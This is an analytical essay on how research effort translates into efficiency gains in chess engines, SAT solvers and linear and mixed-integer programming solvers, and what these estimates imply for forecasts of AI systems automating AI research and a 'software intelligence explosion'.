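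First-order methods may not be responsible for the best GPU results. NVIDIA lists dual simplex and barrier methods, as well as PDLP, among the algorithms in its cuOpt software. *GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers* (2025) explains that developers can now run barrier methods on GPUs too, because NVIDIA's software includes a solver for the sparse equations these methods need.

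GPUs matter more by the measure that Koch and colleagues used, which is the speed of a user who always picks the best program for each problem. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* calculates this "virtual best", which in January 2026 was more than three times as fast as the best single program and almost five times as fast as COPT on an ordinary processor. GPUs and older methods evidently do well on different problems. Someone who repeated the 2022 study with GPU programs in the new group might therefore find a large speedup, but would have to attribute much of it to hardware.

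Mittelmann (2019) also tested four programs on twelve very large LPs with NVIDIA's newer B200 GPU, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, slides that he extended in March 2026. Between them, the programs solved eleven of the LPs. The largest of these had 250 million variables and a billion nonzero coefficients, and HPR-LP solved it in 41 minutes. But the most successful program, cuPDLPx, solved only eight, and several programs ran out of memory. Some of these LPs may be newly solvable in practice, which would make GPU methods a burst for very large models. However, Mittelmann reports no tests of the ordinary programs on these LPs, and size alone doesn't rule those programs out, since Xpress could already solve an LP with over 200 million variables in about an hour and a half, according to Koch and colleagues.

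First-order methods perform worse when users demand more accuracy. In another of Mittelmann's tests, on 21 problems with quadratic objectives, HPR-QP, a relative of HPR-LP, solved 19 problems with a tolerance of 10^−4 but only 15 with 10^−8, and its average time more than tripled. Continuing to an exact corner takes extra time even after an accurate barrier solution. In the 2025 tests, it added 52 percent to COPT's average time and 246 percent to MOSEK's.

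A benchmark by the software company GAMS measures how quickly MIP solvers find good whole-number solutions. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) reports that cuOpt's average score, where lower is better, fell from 0.0887 to 0.0426 between two releases on the same GPU, a twofold gain from software alone. Commercial solvers running on CPUs still did better, averaging 0.0132.

### Research effort and withheld results

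GAMS's *Progress in MINLP Solver Technology* (2022) observes that companies do most of the work on leading LP and MIP programs. They seldom disclose how much work that is, though Gurobi is a partial exception. Mittelmann records that Zonghao Gu and Edward Rothberg wrote its first version in nine months, and Bixby reports that it performed about as well as CPLEX 11, the result of development since 1991. Gu and Rothberg had both published papers on MIP with Bixby during the CPLEX years, so they already knew which ideas worked. The nine months therefore show how long experts took to rebuild a program and exclude the time spent discovering those ideas.

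More companies entered the field after 2018. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists COPT from Cardinal Operations in 2019, MindOpt from Alibaba in 2020, OptVerse from Huawei in 2021 and LeOPT from Lenovo in 2022. In 2025 Mittelmann counted 25 programs under active development across all kinds of optimisation, 14 of them commercial. Total effort has probably risen, but much of it must have gone into catching up with existing solvers. Four years after its launch, COPT solved 212 of 240 problems within two hours in Mittelmann's 2023 MIP test, and Gurobi solved 227.

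Open-source projects have published more about their staff but have not kept up. *MIP-DD* (Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner, 2024) cites a SCIP publication with 31 authors, far more than the two people who wrote the first Gurobi, although many of the 31 may have contributed only part-time. In Mittelmann's tests, SCIP solved 137 of the 240 problems in 2023 and 136 in the run reported in 2026, while HiGHS, another open-source program, went from 159 to 162. Mittelmann changed the computer and shuffled the problems between the two runs, so these differences are too small to be meaningful. For LP, Koch and colleagues saw very little progress in open-source programs before HiGHS. First-order methods have changed this somewhat, since small academic groups develop several of them and NVIDIA announced in 2025 that it would release cuOpt's PDLP code.

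Reordering the constraints and variables of a model doesn't change its solution, but it can change how long a solver takes. Shuffling a benchmark's models in this way can therefore reveal solvers that developers have tuned to the benchmark. In October 2025 OptVerse was 12 percent quicker than COPT on Mittelmann's MIP test. In a later run with a new random order, OptVerse took 71 percent longer than COPT. Tuning to the old order would explain the reversal, but so might luck or changes in the solvers.

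Comparisons of the strongest programs have become harder to publish. At a conference in 2018, Gurobi advertised that it had been 2.69 times as fast as CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as Xpress on 99 problems in Mittelmann's tests. Gurobi apologised before the conference ended, but the owners of CPLEX and Xpress demanded that Mittelmann remove their results, and he removed Gurobi's as well. Gurobi later returned to his tests. According to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*, it withdrew in August 2024 and MindOpt withdrew that December. His tables therefore can't confirm the gains Gurobi claims for versions 13.0 and 14.0.

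## Exponents and breaks compared across the three fields

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for SAT and linear programming (LP) from a single average growth rate of efficiency for each field and a count of the people who published on it, because they had no long data series like Stockfish's to fit. Their estimates were 3.54 for SAT and 1.08 for LP, compared with 0.825 for Stockfish. If these figures are right, a permanent doubling of effort eventually makes SAT solvers about 12 times as efficient and LP solvers about twice as efficient.

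### From one growth rate to an estimate of r

With random fluctuations included, the Jones law has four unknown numbers, and one growth rate can't determine them. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of possible values, called the prior, and gives more weight to those that make the observed data more probable.

Lambda and beta had the same prior, a distribution with a median of 1, a long upper tail, and a 90 percent range of 0.08 to 12.7. The resulting prior for r also had a median of 1, and its 90 percent range ran from 0.027 to 37.5, a factor of about 1,400. After the update, the 90 percent range was 1.28 to 6.90 for SAT and 0.25 to 3.10 for LP.

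One observation per field narrows the range surprisingly far, probably largely because of an assumption about how fast progress was at the start. Erdil and colleagues set up the prior so that efficiency typically begins by growing at r times the growth rate of effort, the rate at which it would eventually settle. The naive method uses the same relation, so the estimates tend to stay near the naive values (4.17 for SAT and 1.51 for LP). They chose this starting point because efficiency and effort have grown exponentially together in many fields, but they acknowledge that the choice has a large effect. In particular, unusually slow progress tends to be attributed partly to a low r.

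In both fields, the naive estimate of r is near the 75th percentile of the final distribution, so under the model, the odds are about three to one that the true r is lower.

The separate exponents remain almost unknown. For SAT, the median lambda is 2.14, with a 90 percent range from 0.39 to 11.3. At the median, doubling the number of authors would make progress more than four times as fast. This is hard to believe for a field in which many teams make small changes to the same program. It also conflicts with a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, cited by Erdil and colleagues, which found fairly strong diminishing returns when more people do research at once. The Stockfish value of 0.39 is at the bottom of the SAT range. For LP, the medians are 1.26 for lambda and 1.29 for beta, with ranges almost as wide.

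Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes none of the medians as significantly above 1, the threshold in some growth models. That description doesn't fit SAT, where the whole 90 percent range lies above 1. Caution is still justified, because the calculation treats the doubling time and the growth in authors as known exactly. Erdil and colleagues themselves warn that the ranges leave out part of the uncertainty and that a single observation can't show whether the model is wrong.

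### Who counts as a researcher

The author counts come from OpenAlex, a public database that labels academic papers by subject. Erdil and colleagues counted distinct authors with papers labeled "boolean satisfiability problem" for SAT and "linear programming" for LP.

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the naive r gives the growth rate of the number of authors. SAT efficiency doubled every two years, or grew about 35 percent a year, and dividing by 4.17 gives author growth of about 8 percent a year. In LP, efficiency grew 11 percent a year and the number of authors about 7 percent. At these rates, the number of authors rose almost sixfold in SAT between 1997 and 2018 and a little more than fourfold in LP between 1998 and 2018. The paper gives no yearly counts, so it is unclear how much effort varied from year to year, or whether the new authors arrived before or after the main gains.

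These authors are not necessarily the people who made the solvers faster. A transport researcher who uses CPLEX to plan bus routes adds one author to the LP count if the paper carries the label. A CPLEX developer who publishes nothing adds none, although companies do most of the work on the leading LP solvers. The SAT count is probably more accurate because SAT solver developers usually publish, but it can also include theorists and people who only use the solvers.

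The value of r can fall above or below 1 depending on who is counted. If the number of people who improved LP solvers grew half as fast as the number of authors, the naive r would be 3.0 instead of 1.5. If it grew twice as fast, r would be 0.75. Some of the same people also worked on mixed-integer programming (MIP). Using the fiftyfold gain in MIP instead of the ninefold gain in LP, with the same author count, raises the naive r to 2.7.

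### A doubling time taken from Moore's law

The efficiency figure for LP is based on the ninefold speedup that Koch and colleagues measured over about 20 years. The two-year doubling time for SAT was inferred rather than measured. In the abstract of *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider concluded that algorithms had "at least as much impact" as hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this sentence with Moore's law, which they took to mean that hardware efficiency doubles every two years, and gave SAT solvers the same doubling time. Over 21 years this amounts to a gain of about 1,450-fold.

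Fichte and colleagues counted solved formulas and did not measure such a gain. Erdil and colleagues also treated "at least as much", which is a lower limit, as an equality. Fichte and colleagues cautioned that their conclusions might not hold for other formulas or solvers.

Moore's law is also a poor guide to the speed of a solver that uses one processor core. It describes the number of components on a chip, and would imply about a 1,000-fold gain over the 20 years between the two computers in the experiment. Koch and colleagues measured only about a 20-fold gain in LP solving between a Pentium III, the type of processor in the older computer, and a modern machine. If hardware also made SAT solving 20 times as fast, and 15 years of better solvers gave the same speedup, then efficiency doubled every 3.5 years and the naive r is about 2.4.

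Competition timings lead to a similar estimate. Grace found that formulas took 35 percent less time to solve on average after two years. At that rate efficiency doubles every 3.2 years, and the naive r falls from 4.17 to about 2.6, provided that the number of authors also grew by 8 percent a year in this period. If the Bayesian range shifted down in the same proportion, it would run from about 0.8 to 4.3 and now include 1, though a proper recalculation might move the two ends by different amounts.

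But 2.6 is not precise either. The same calculation gives an r of 1.7 for 2007 to 2009 and 5.4 for 2009 to 2011. The result also depends on the method of averaging. Grace took the ordinary average of the ratios between later and earlier times, whereas Bixby used geometric means for LP, as did Koch and colleagues. Grace describes most of the ratios as spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. If they were spread exactly evenly, the ordinary average would be 0.5 and the geometric mean 0.37, which implies growth about 1.4 times as fast. That would raise r from 2.6 to about 3.7. Using a geometric mean would also reduce the bias from lucky runs, because luck in the first year and luck in the second would roughly cancel.

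An r between 2 and 4 is therefore plausible for SAT if the author count is a good measure of effort. Progress in both fields looks slow compared with the doubling every one to two years that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes as common for algorithms in computer science.

### Efficiency and effort side by side

The table gives the main measurements from the three fields, with MIP listed separately. Growth rates are for software alone, as far as the tests could isolate it.

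| Field | Period | Growth in efficiency | Change in effort | Quality of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, best programs | 1985–2007 | 19–33% a year | Unknown; mostly one or two named authors per program | Long rating record, uncertain conversion from Elo |
| Chess, Rybka | 2008 | 3.5- to 8-fold | Unknown | One list changed its hardware at the same time |
| Stockfish | 2016–2018 | About 100% a year | Tests up 23% a year on average, 2013–2023 | Good for efficiency and tests |
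| Stockfish, NNUE | August 2020 | 2- to 5-fold | Preparation in shogi not counted | Good for efficiency |
| Stockfish | 2021–2024 | About 100% a year or more | Network training not counted | Good for efficiency, incomplete for effort |
| SAT, clause learning | 1994–1996 | 62- to 15,500-fold on two formulas | Unknown; small teams | Hand-picked formulas, unknown computers |
| SAT competitions | 2007–2011 | 24% a year | Authors up 8% a year, 1997–2018 | Many timings, but only two intervals |
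| SAT competitions | 2011–2021 | No rate; 43% more formulas solved | Same author count; entries increasingly share code | Same computers and formulas for all solvers |
| LP | 1988–2002 | 74% a year | Unknown | Many real models, but several tests multiplied together |
| LP | 2001–2020 | 12% a year | Authors up 7% a year, 1998–2018 | 56 models; some gains from extra cores |
| MIP | 2001–2020 | 22% a year | No separate count | 105 models; many others too hard for old programs |

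Only Stockfish has the dated series needed to test whether an exponent is stable. In the other fields, we can still check whether the proposed exponents are compatible with what happened before and after a new method was introduced.

### Chess before and after Rybka and NNUE

Gains were steady from 1985 to 2007, with no burst or sign of exhaustion. Because nobody recorded the research effort, these gains are compatible with a stable exponent but also with almost any other smooth relation between effort and gains.

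Rybka's jump in 2008 meets the first condition for a burst, a large gain in a short time, but we don't know whether its developer's effort stayed level. We also can't compare the rates before and after the jump, because the CCRL archive that Grace used begins only in 2006 and the ratings after 2008 are unreliable. Without effort data, we can't tell from the flat ratings up to 2013 whether there was exhaustion.

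The comparison is much better for NNUE because testers can run Stockfish versions from before and after 2020 on the same machine. Efficiency doubled about once a year both before and after the burst, but the exponents that Erdil and colleagues fitted imply that the rate fell to a little over half its earlier value.

Stockfish therefore appears to fail the test for a stable exponent. The measurements may explain part of the failure, because the earlier rate depends on a conversion from Elo and the later one comes from time handicaps. But only a large error could hide a fall of almost half, so NNUE probably made further improvements possible beyond its own gain. Stockfish also doesn't show exhaustion, since version 18 ended the 2025 pause.

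### SAT before and after clause learning

No one measured how fast solvers were improving before 1994 on the formulas that gained most from clause learning, so the rates can't be compared directly. But Marques-Silva's earlier collection includes times from 1994, 1996, 1998 and 2001, which allow a comparison between the jump and the years after it.

Four of the formulas have usable times in every later year. Their geometric mean speedup was at least 1,190-fold from 1994 to 1996, about 6-fold from 1996 to 1998, and about 11-fold from 1998 to 2001. One of them, dubois100, was unsolved after 3,000 seconds in 1994 and took 11.85 seconds in 1996, 0.08 in 1998 and 0.01 in 2001. The computers may have changed between those years. Even if hardware accounted for a threefold speedup in each of the two later intervals, efficiency would still have grown by about 40 percent a year after 1996.

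Such growth is incompatible with the median beta of 0.65 that Erdil and colleagues report for SAT. With that beta and constant effort, solvers would have had to improve about a hundred times as fast before the 1,190-fold gain as after it, which is absurd. Either beta was close to zero on these formulas, or clause learning gave developers new improvements to find, such as watched literals and better rules for choosing guesses. The second seems more likely, because those improvements either depend on learned clauses or matter more when a solver has many of them. However, these hand-picked formulas may exaggerate the later gains too.

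The record can't be extended from these four formulas to the later competitions, because by 2001 each took only 0.01 or 0.02 seconds to solve, too little time to measure further progress. The growth of 24 percent a year after 2007 was measured on different and mostly harder formulas, so the difference in growth between the two sets doesn't show that the returns to effort fell.

Biere and colleagues compared SAT solvers from the competition era on the same formulas, but the date of the second major jump depends on which formulas they used. It came in 2016 on older sets and in 2019 on the 2021 and 2022 sets. They attribute the jump to a combination of local search, more aggressive variable elimination, and rephasing, in which a solver periodically resets the values it tries first. These methods arrived over several years, so the improvement may be sudden on one set of formulas and gradual on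 another.

Work by Biere and colleagues provides some independent evidence of a break around 2016. They grouped the solvers automatically by how similar their solving times were on 2,000 formulas. The three main groups contained solvers from before the general use of preprocessing, later solvers from before 2016, and solvers from 2016 onwards. The grouping shows that the solvers began to behave differently, but it does not measure how much more efficient they became.

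The recovery in SAT solving after 2014 rules out the possibility that the field had run out of improvements. Testing for a stable exponent would require converting the counts of solved formulas into efficiency and measuring effort in a way that accounts for shared code.

### LP before and after the 1990s

LP has the sharpest change between two periods. Its efficiency grew by 74 percent a year from 1988 to 2002 and by 12 percent a year from 2001 to 2020. The two figures come from different models, and Bixby's choice of methods makes the earlier rate somewhat too high for a strict comparison. These differences probably don't explain the whole drop, which is fivefold when measured as continuous growth (from 55 to 11 percent a year).

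The median exponents for LP predict a far larger drop in growth. Between 1995 and 2010, roughly the middles of the two periods, efficiency rose by a factor of about 120. With a beta of 1.29 and a lambda of 1.26, growth should have fallen by a similar factor, even if the number of authors tripled. The two medians need not occur together, and a beta of about 0.5 could reproduce the averages. But growth should then have declined throughout the 1990s. Instead, CPLEX improved at least as fast at the end of the decade as before, and then progress slowed abruptly. A single smooth curve doesn't fit this history unless effort also fell abruptly, and nobody recorded how much work on LP continued.

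The dual simplex method may have produced a burst in 1994, when CPLEX 3.0 was almost 5.5 times as fast as its predecessor. Across all releases from 1988 to 1997, CPLEX became an estimated 22 times as fast. If that includes the 5.5-fold gain, the remaining fourfold gain amounts to only about 17 percent a year, not far above the later 12 percent. This calculation is speculative because the 5.5-fold gain comes from mixed-integer models and the 22-fold gain from linear ones. Still, progress between bursts may have hardly changed, and LP may have slowed after 2002 mainly because no comparable burst followed.

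The LP record after 2004 comes closer to exhaustion than any other in the table. It does not meet the test, because developers had moved some of their effort to mixed-integer programming (MIP) and LP gains later resumed. MIP shows no exhaustion between 2001 and 2020. We can't directly compare its rates before and after the burst of 1998, because the old programs failed on so many of the newer problems.

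### How an average hides a burst

Averaging over a long period can make a burst of progress look like a steady return to effort. Suppose effort grows by 8 percent a year for 20 years and efficiency grows by 10 percent a year, both measured as continuous rates. The naive r is 1.25. If one new method also multiplies efficiency by 100 in a single year, average efficiency growth rises to 33 percent a year and r rises to 4.1, almost exactly the naive value for SAT. Someone who sees only the start and the end can't distinguish this history from one in which each doubling of effort reliably brought large gains. If the period had begun after the burst, r would have been 1.25.

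In LP, the estimate of r depends on the dates chosen. Erdil and colleagues used the period of slow progress after the 1990s, which gives a naive r of 1.5. If the number of authors had also grown by 7 percent a year in the earlier period, Bixby's figures for 1988 to 2002 would give an r of about 7.6, and the two periods together would give about 4.3. LP would then appear to have higher returns than SAT.

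Averaging over many problems hides bursts as well. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* attributes part of the smoothness of the gains in CPLEX and Gurobi to the wide range of problems in the test. If a method makes a tenth of the problems 1,000 times faster to solve and leaves the rest unchanged, the geometric mean speedup is only about 2. A series of such methods, each useful for a different tenth, would look like regular doubling, although every user would see one sudden jump and years of no change.

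Time limits can further understate a burst of progress, because a run that would have taken ten years may count as only a day. A long continuous curve, such as Bixby's chart of integer programming from 1990 to 2019 in *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), therefore isn't evidence that ideas arrived at a constant rate.

A new method can also make r look higher when it attracts researchers. Suppose that ten people work on a solver and efficiency grows by 10 percent a year. One of them finds a method that opens up many further improvements, ten more people join because of it, and growth rises to 40 percent a year. An analyst who compares the two periods will conclude that lambda is 2, because effort doubled while growth quadrupled. If the true lambda is 0.5, the extra people raised growth only from 10 to about 14 percent, and the rest of the increase came from the method. With the same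 beta, the estimated r is four times too high. The analyst might be able to tell from yearly data that the new researchers arrived after the first gains, but not from a 20-year average.

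## How far the three fields carry over to AI research

AI forecasters study returns to effort in chess, SAT and linear programming to learn what would happen if AI systems did AI research. Making an AI researcher more efficient would add to the number of researchers, because the same computers could run more copies of it, whereas a better chess program or solver does not add to the number of people who improve it.

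### The threshold at r = 1

Epoch AI works out the consequence by letting A stand for the amount of research that AI systems do per unit of computing. If they do all the research, and the stock of computing, c, stays fixed, research effort is I = cA. The Jones law then becomes:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = theta · c^lambda · A^(lambda − beta)

If lambda is larger than beta, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If the two are equal, A grows at a constant rate. If lambda is smaller, the growth rate falls but never reaches zero.

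Each doubling of A takes 2^(beta − lambda) times as long as the one before. Since beta is lambda/r, this factor equals 2^(lambda(1/r − 1)). So r determines whether the doublings speed up or slow down, and lambda affects how quickly. The table uses an assumed first doubling time of 30 days.

| r | lambda | Tenth doubling | First 10 doublings (1,000-fold) | First 20 doublings (a million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
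| 0.8 | 1 | 143 days | 738 days | 4,915 days |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 48 days | 383 days | 1,028 days |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 22 days | 258 days | 440 days |
| 1.2 | 1 | 11 days | 188 days | 248 days |

With r at 1.2, the equation makes A infinite after 275 days if lambda is 1 and after 881 days if lambda is 0.3. A cannot actually become infinite, so the equation must fail before then.

Progress can be very fast on either side of the threshold. At the exponents that Erdil and colleagues fitted to Stockfish, each doubling would take only 6 percent longer than the last, and A would grow almost 4,000-fold before the doubling time doubled. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a similar example with r = 0.7 and lambda = 1. If the first doubling takes a month, AI software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

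### How Epoch AI and Forethought use the estimates

Epoch AI's median estimates of r, the returns to research effort, are above 1 for SAT solvers, linear programming, computer vision and reinforcement learning, and slightly below 1 for Stockfish, which it gives the most weight because the data are best. It considers it very plausible that returns to software research exceed 1, but doesn't think the data are strong evidence that software alone could drive accelerating progress. It also notes that the model needs a measure of how efficiently programs run, but the computer vision data measure training costs and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs.

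On that last point, chess, SAT and LP are better matches, since their efficiency factors measure how much computation a program needs. But we can't tell which side of the threshold r is on from Stockfish, the best data set, because other reasonable conversions from Elo give an r of about 0.56 or 1.13.

In a report for Forethought, a research organisation, Eth and Davidson call accelerating progress on fixed hardware a "software intelligence explosion". They list Epoch AI's estimates for chess, SAT and LP, but regard computer vision, with an r of 1.4, as closer to modern AI. After allowing for improvements that training efficiency doesn't capture, such as better prompting and new abilities, they arrive at a best guess for r of 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power would stay fixed.

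Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also start from computer vision, and adjust the figure step by step:

| Reason for the adjustment | r |
|---|---|
| Starting value, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Computing for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
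| Researchers could no longer exploit ever larger computers | 1.7 |
| Returns decline as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

They treat 1.2 as the median of a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 percent chance that progress would at first accelerate. Their simulations also give about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress at recent rates would happen within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten years would.

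This calculation does not draw directly on chess, SAT or LP. The adjustments matter more than the starting value. Without the first adjustment, the final r would be 0.6, and without the one for ever larger computers, it would be about 2.1. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

### An estimate from 2026

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues drop the assumption that AI systems do all the research. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: r, how much research effort rises when AI systems become more capable, and how much more capable they become when algorithms improve. If AI did all the research, and every 1 percent gain in efficiency added 1 percent to effort, the second and third numbers would multiply to 1, and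 the condition would again be that r exceeds 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because both the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index, so each point would have to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or 15 percent. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive, after a period in which its models gained 16 points. That is about 9 percent per point, so the feedback is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger.

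The difference between 9 and 15 makes the result look more secure than it is. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms grows tenfold a year. If effort still tripled, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, below the 9 percent they calculate. An error in the other direction is just as likely. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, and research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months.

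### Fields chosen because they improved

Chess, SAT and LP became popular examples partly because their programs improved so much. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, criticise the 2010 report by the US President's Council for generalising from linear solvers alone. They surveyed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, and grouped the algorithms into 113 families by the problem they solve, such as sorting a list.

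In just under half of the families, algorithms hardly improved at all. In 14 percent, they improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, typically because somebody replaced a method that needed exponential time with one that did not. The rest lie between these extremes, and the typical gain depends on the size of the problem:

| Number of inputs | Median yearly improvement | Families that improved faster than hardware |
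|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Eth and Davidson use the 28 percent to roughly estimate r for algorithms in general. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year, so r would be about 4. They advise readers to treat this figure with great caution. Using the median for 1,000 inputs instead would have given an r of about 0.9, so the choice of problem size alone can move the estimate across the threshold.

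The survey is better evidence about rates of progress than about returns to effort. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some of the stagnant families received little attention and that others had already reached the mathematical optimum. If nobody worked on a problem, its lack of progress doesn't indicate a low r. They also count an algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem. The 315-fold gain in the simplex method would not count, and neither would clause learning, because SAT solvers still need exponential time on the worst formulas. Some families that appear stagnant may have had similar gains in practice.

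AI research is not a typical field either. Companies invest in it because AI systems have improved quickly, so other fast-moving fields may be a fairer comparison than the median family. But the survey still undermines any argument that AI software must keep improving because software in general does.

### Whether labour can replace computing

Computers became faster throughout the history of all three fields, so none of them shows how fast programs improve when computing stays fixed. Epoch AI suspects that better hardware helped researchers find better algorithms, which would make software progress harder once hardware stopped improving.

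A calculation with the SAT figures shows how much this could matter. The naive r of about 4.2 compares efficiency with the number of authors, which grew by 8 percent a year. Suppose the computing available for experiments grew by 35 percent a year, as fast as efficiency, and that labour and computing contribute equally to research. Total research input then grew by about 21.5 percent a year, and r for both inputs together is 1.6. If only labour can grow, r halves to 0.8.

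The problem is even more direct for Stockfish, because the tests used to measure research effort on Stockfish consist mostly of computing. The test games have fixed time limits, so a more efficient Stockfish doesn't finish more games on the same computers. With fixed hardware, measured effort could hardly rise unless developers shortened the games or needed fewer per test.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing that many AI experiments need. If researchers could train a system the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on a laptop, they could run far more experiments of that size. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems that used less than a thousandth as much computing. AI researchers might also design better experiments, catch errors before an experiment runs, and concentrate on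 methods that need little computing, such as prompting.

Davidson and Houlden add that the most important experiments use about as much computing as training the leading systems. That amount has grown along with the supply of computing, so companies can't run more of these experiments than before, yet progress has continued. This is a good argument that progress doesn't depend on running ever more of these experiments, but it doesn't show that progress would continue if they also stopped getting larger.

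Some evidence suggests that better algorithms help more at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for training language models improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the largest. In the extreme case, better algorithms would help only as long as computers kept getting larger. But researchers may have developed algorithms for large computers because they expected to have them, just as developers of chess programs and SAT solvers seem to have adapted their programs to newer machines. If computing stopped growing, AI researchers might look for different improvements.

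If computing stayed fixed, the slowdown in research would depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Davidson and Houlden assume it is 1. The table shows what would happen if labour and computing started with equal weight, and labour then rose 900-fold while computing stayed the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in total research input |
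|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold |
| 2 | 240-fold |

At the starting point, 1 percent more labour adds 0.5 percent to research input in all three cases, so records in which labour and computing grew together can't show which case applies. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI companies from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but their findings were inconclusive. Companies could learn more by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, though this would be expensive.

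### Efficiency at a fixed task and new abilities

The efficiency factor leaves out anything older programs could not do at all, but Eth and Davidson argue that AI has become more useful mainly through new abilities. They include these in r by counting a new ability as a doubling of software if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies would.

Converting gains in ability into an equivalent number of copies requires an exchange rate. Davidson and Houlden count a doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of the number of copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Results from chess are a reason to doubt any fixed rate, because the Elo gain from doubling computing power depends heavily on the level of play. In mixed-integer programming, old programs failed to solve many problems within a day, so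 nobody can say how many copies or hours would equal a new program.

Chess programs and solvers are also unusually easy to test, because a computer can count wins or check an answer. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to help most with the parts of AI research that are similarly easy to check, such as making code run faster. New architectures are harder to evaluate. If AI improves only one part of the training process, the gains eventually run out. For example, if two steps each account for half the cost of training, making one of them free would only halve the total cost.

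AI research is also growing much faster than the older fields did. The number of authors grew by 7 or 8 percent a year in LP and SAT, while the staff of leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. Faster growth helps measurement in one way, because efficiency settles into its long-run growth sooner. With Stockfish's lambda and effort tripling every year, the influence of the starting point would halve in 1.6 years instead of almost eight. A naive estimate from AI's own data could therefore be more accurate than the naive estimate for Stockfish.

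### Beyond the observed range of effort

Davidson and Houlden assume that automation would at first replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labour. None of the three fields has data on anything similar.

| Measure of effort | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LP authors, 1998–2018 | a little over 4-fold | 2.1 |
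| SAT authors, 1997–2018 | almost 6-fold | 2.5 |
| Stockfish tests, 2013–2023 | about 8-fold | 3 |
| AI research labour after automation | 900-fold | 9.8 |

After that, every doubling of A would add another doubling of effort.

The Jones law assumes that doubling effort speeds up progress by the same factor, however large the effort already is. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. Engineers can't double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, however many of them join, because they have to find, build and test improvements, usually in several rounds. Some steps in AI research also have to wait for others, and a million AI researchers would make little progress if they all pursued the same idea.

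An invented example shows how a limit of this kind could go unnoticed. Suppose useful effort equals I/(1 + I/100), so it can never exceed 100 no matter how many researchers there are. As I rises from 1 to 8, useful effort rises 7.5-fold. An analyst who fits a constant exponent to this range will get 0.97, which differs from 1 by less than half the standard error of Stockfish's lambda. At I = 900, the fitted exponent predicts a useful effort of about 720, but the true value is 90.

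Trammell adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers work at once. Whichever is scarcer, this technology or research effort, then limits progress. If the technology improves at least as fast as effort grows, the usual threshold still applies. If it improves more slowly than effort but faster than the technology being researched, progress still accelerates without limit, but less quickly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate only once.

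In Trammell's model too, progress on fixed hardware does not explode if r is below 1, but it may or may not explode if r is above 1. The model therefore weakens conclusions drawn from high estimates of r, such as the one for SAT, more than those drawn from low estimates.

Trammell thinks automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since copies can share code and results without years of training. They could also become more intelligent, which counting researchers would not measure. He proposes an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work on one problem for a fixed time, such as training a small language model more efficiently. This would show when extra agents begin to duplicate one another's work.

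Fitted exponents can still give a rough guess at the first effect of automation. With Stockfish's lambda of 0.39, 900 times as much effort would make progress about 14 times as fast, with a range of 8 to 25 for one standard error either way. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. One of their methods, which treats the number of researchers and their speed separately, gives 15. The agreement with Stockfish isn't strong confirmation, because the Stockfish figure comes from doublings of the number of tests, and nobody has observed researchers who think 30 times as fast.

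An exponent fitted over two or three doublings of research effort is most useful for predicting the effect of the next doubling. If AI takes over research gradually, analysts could re-estimate the exponents after each increase in effort and would never have to extrapolate far. A sudden 900-fold increase would require them to extrapolate far beyond their data.

### Ceilings

Returns must also fall eventually because no program can become infinitely efficient. In chess, a program that never loses has no room left to improve its results. Strong programs already draw most of their games, and if perfect play leads to a draw, Elo ratings must eventually level off. Efficiency (A) could still rise after that, because a later program might play equally well with less computing.

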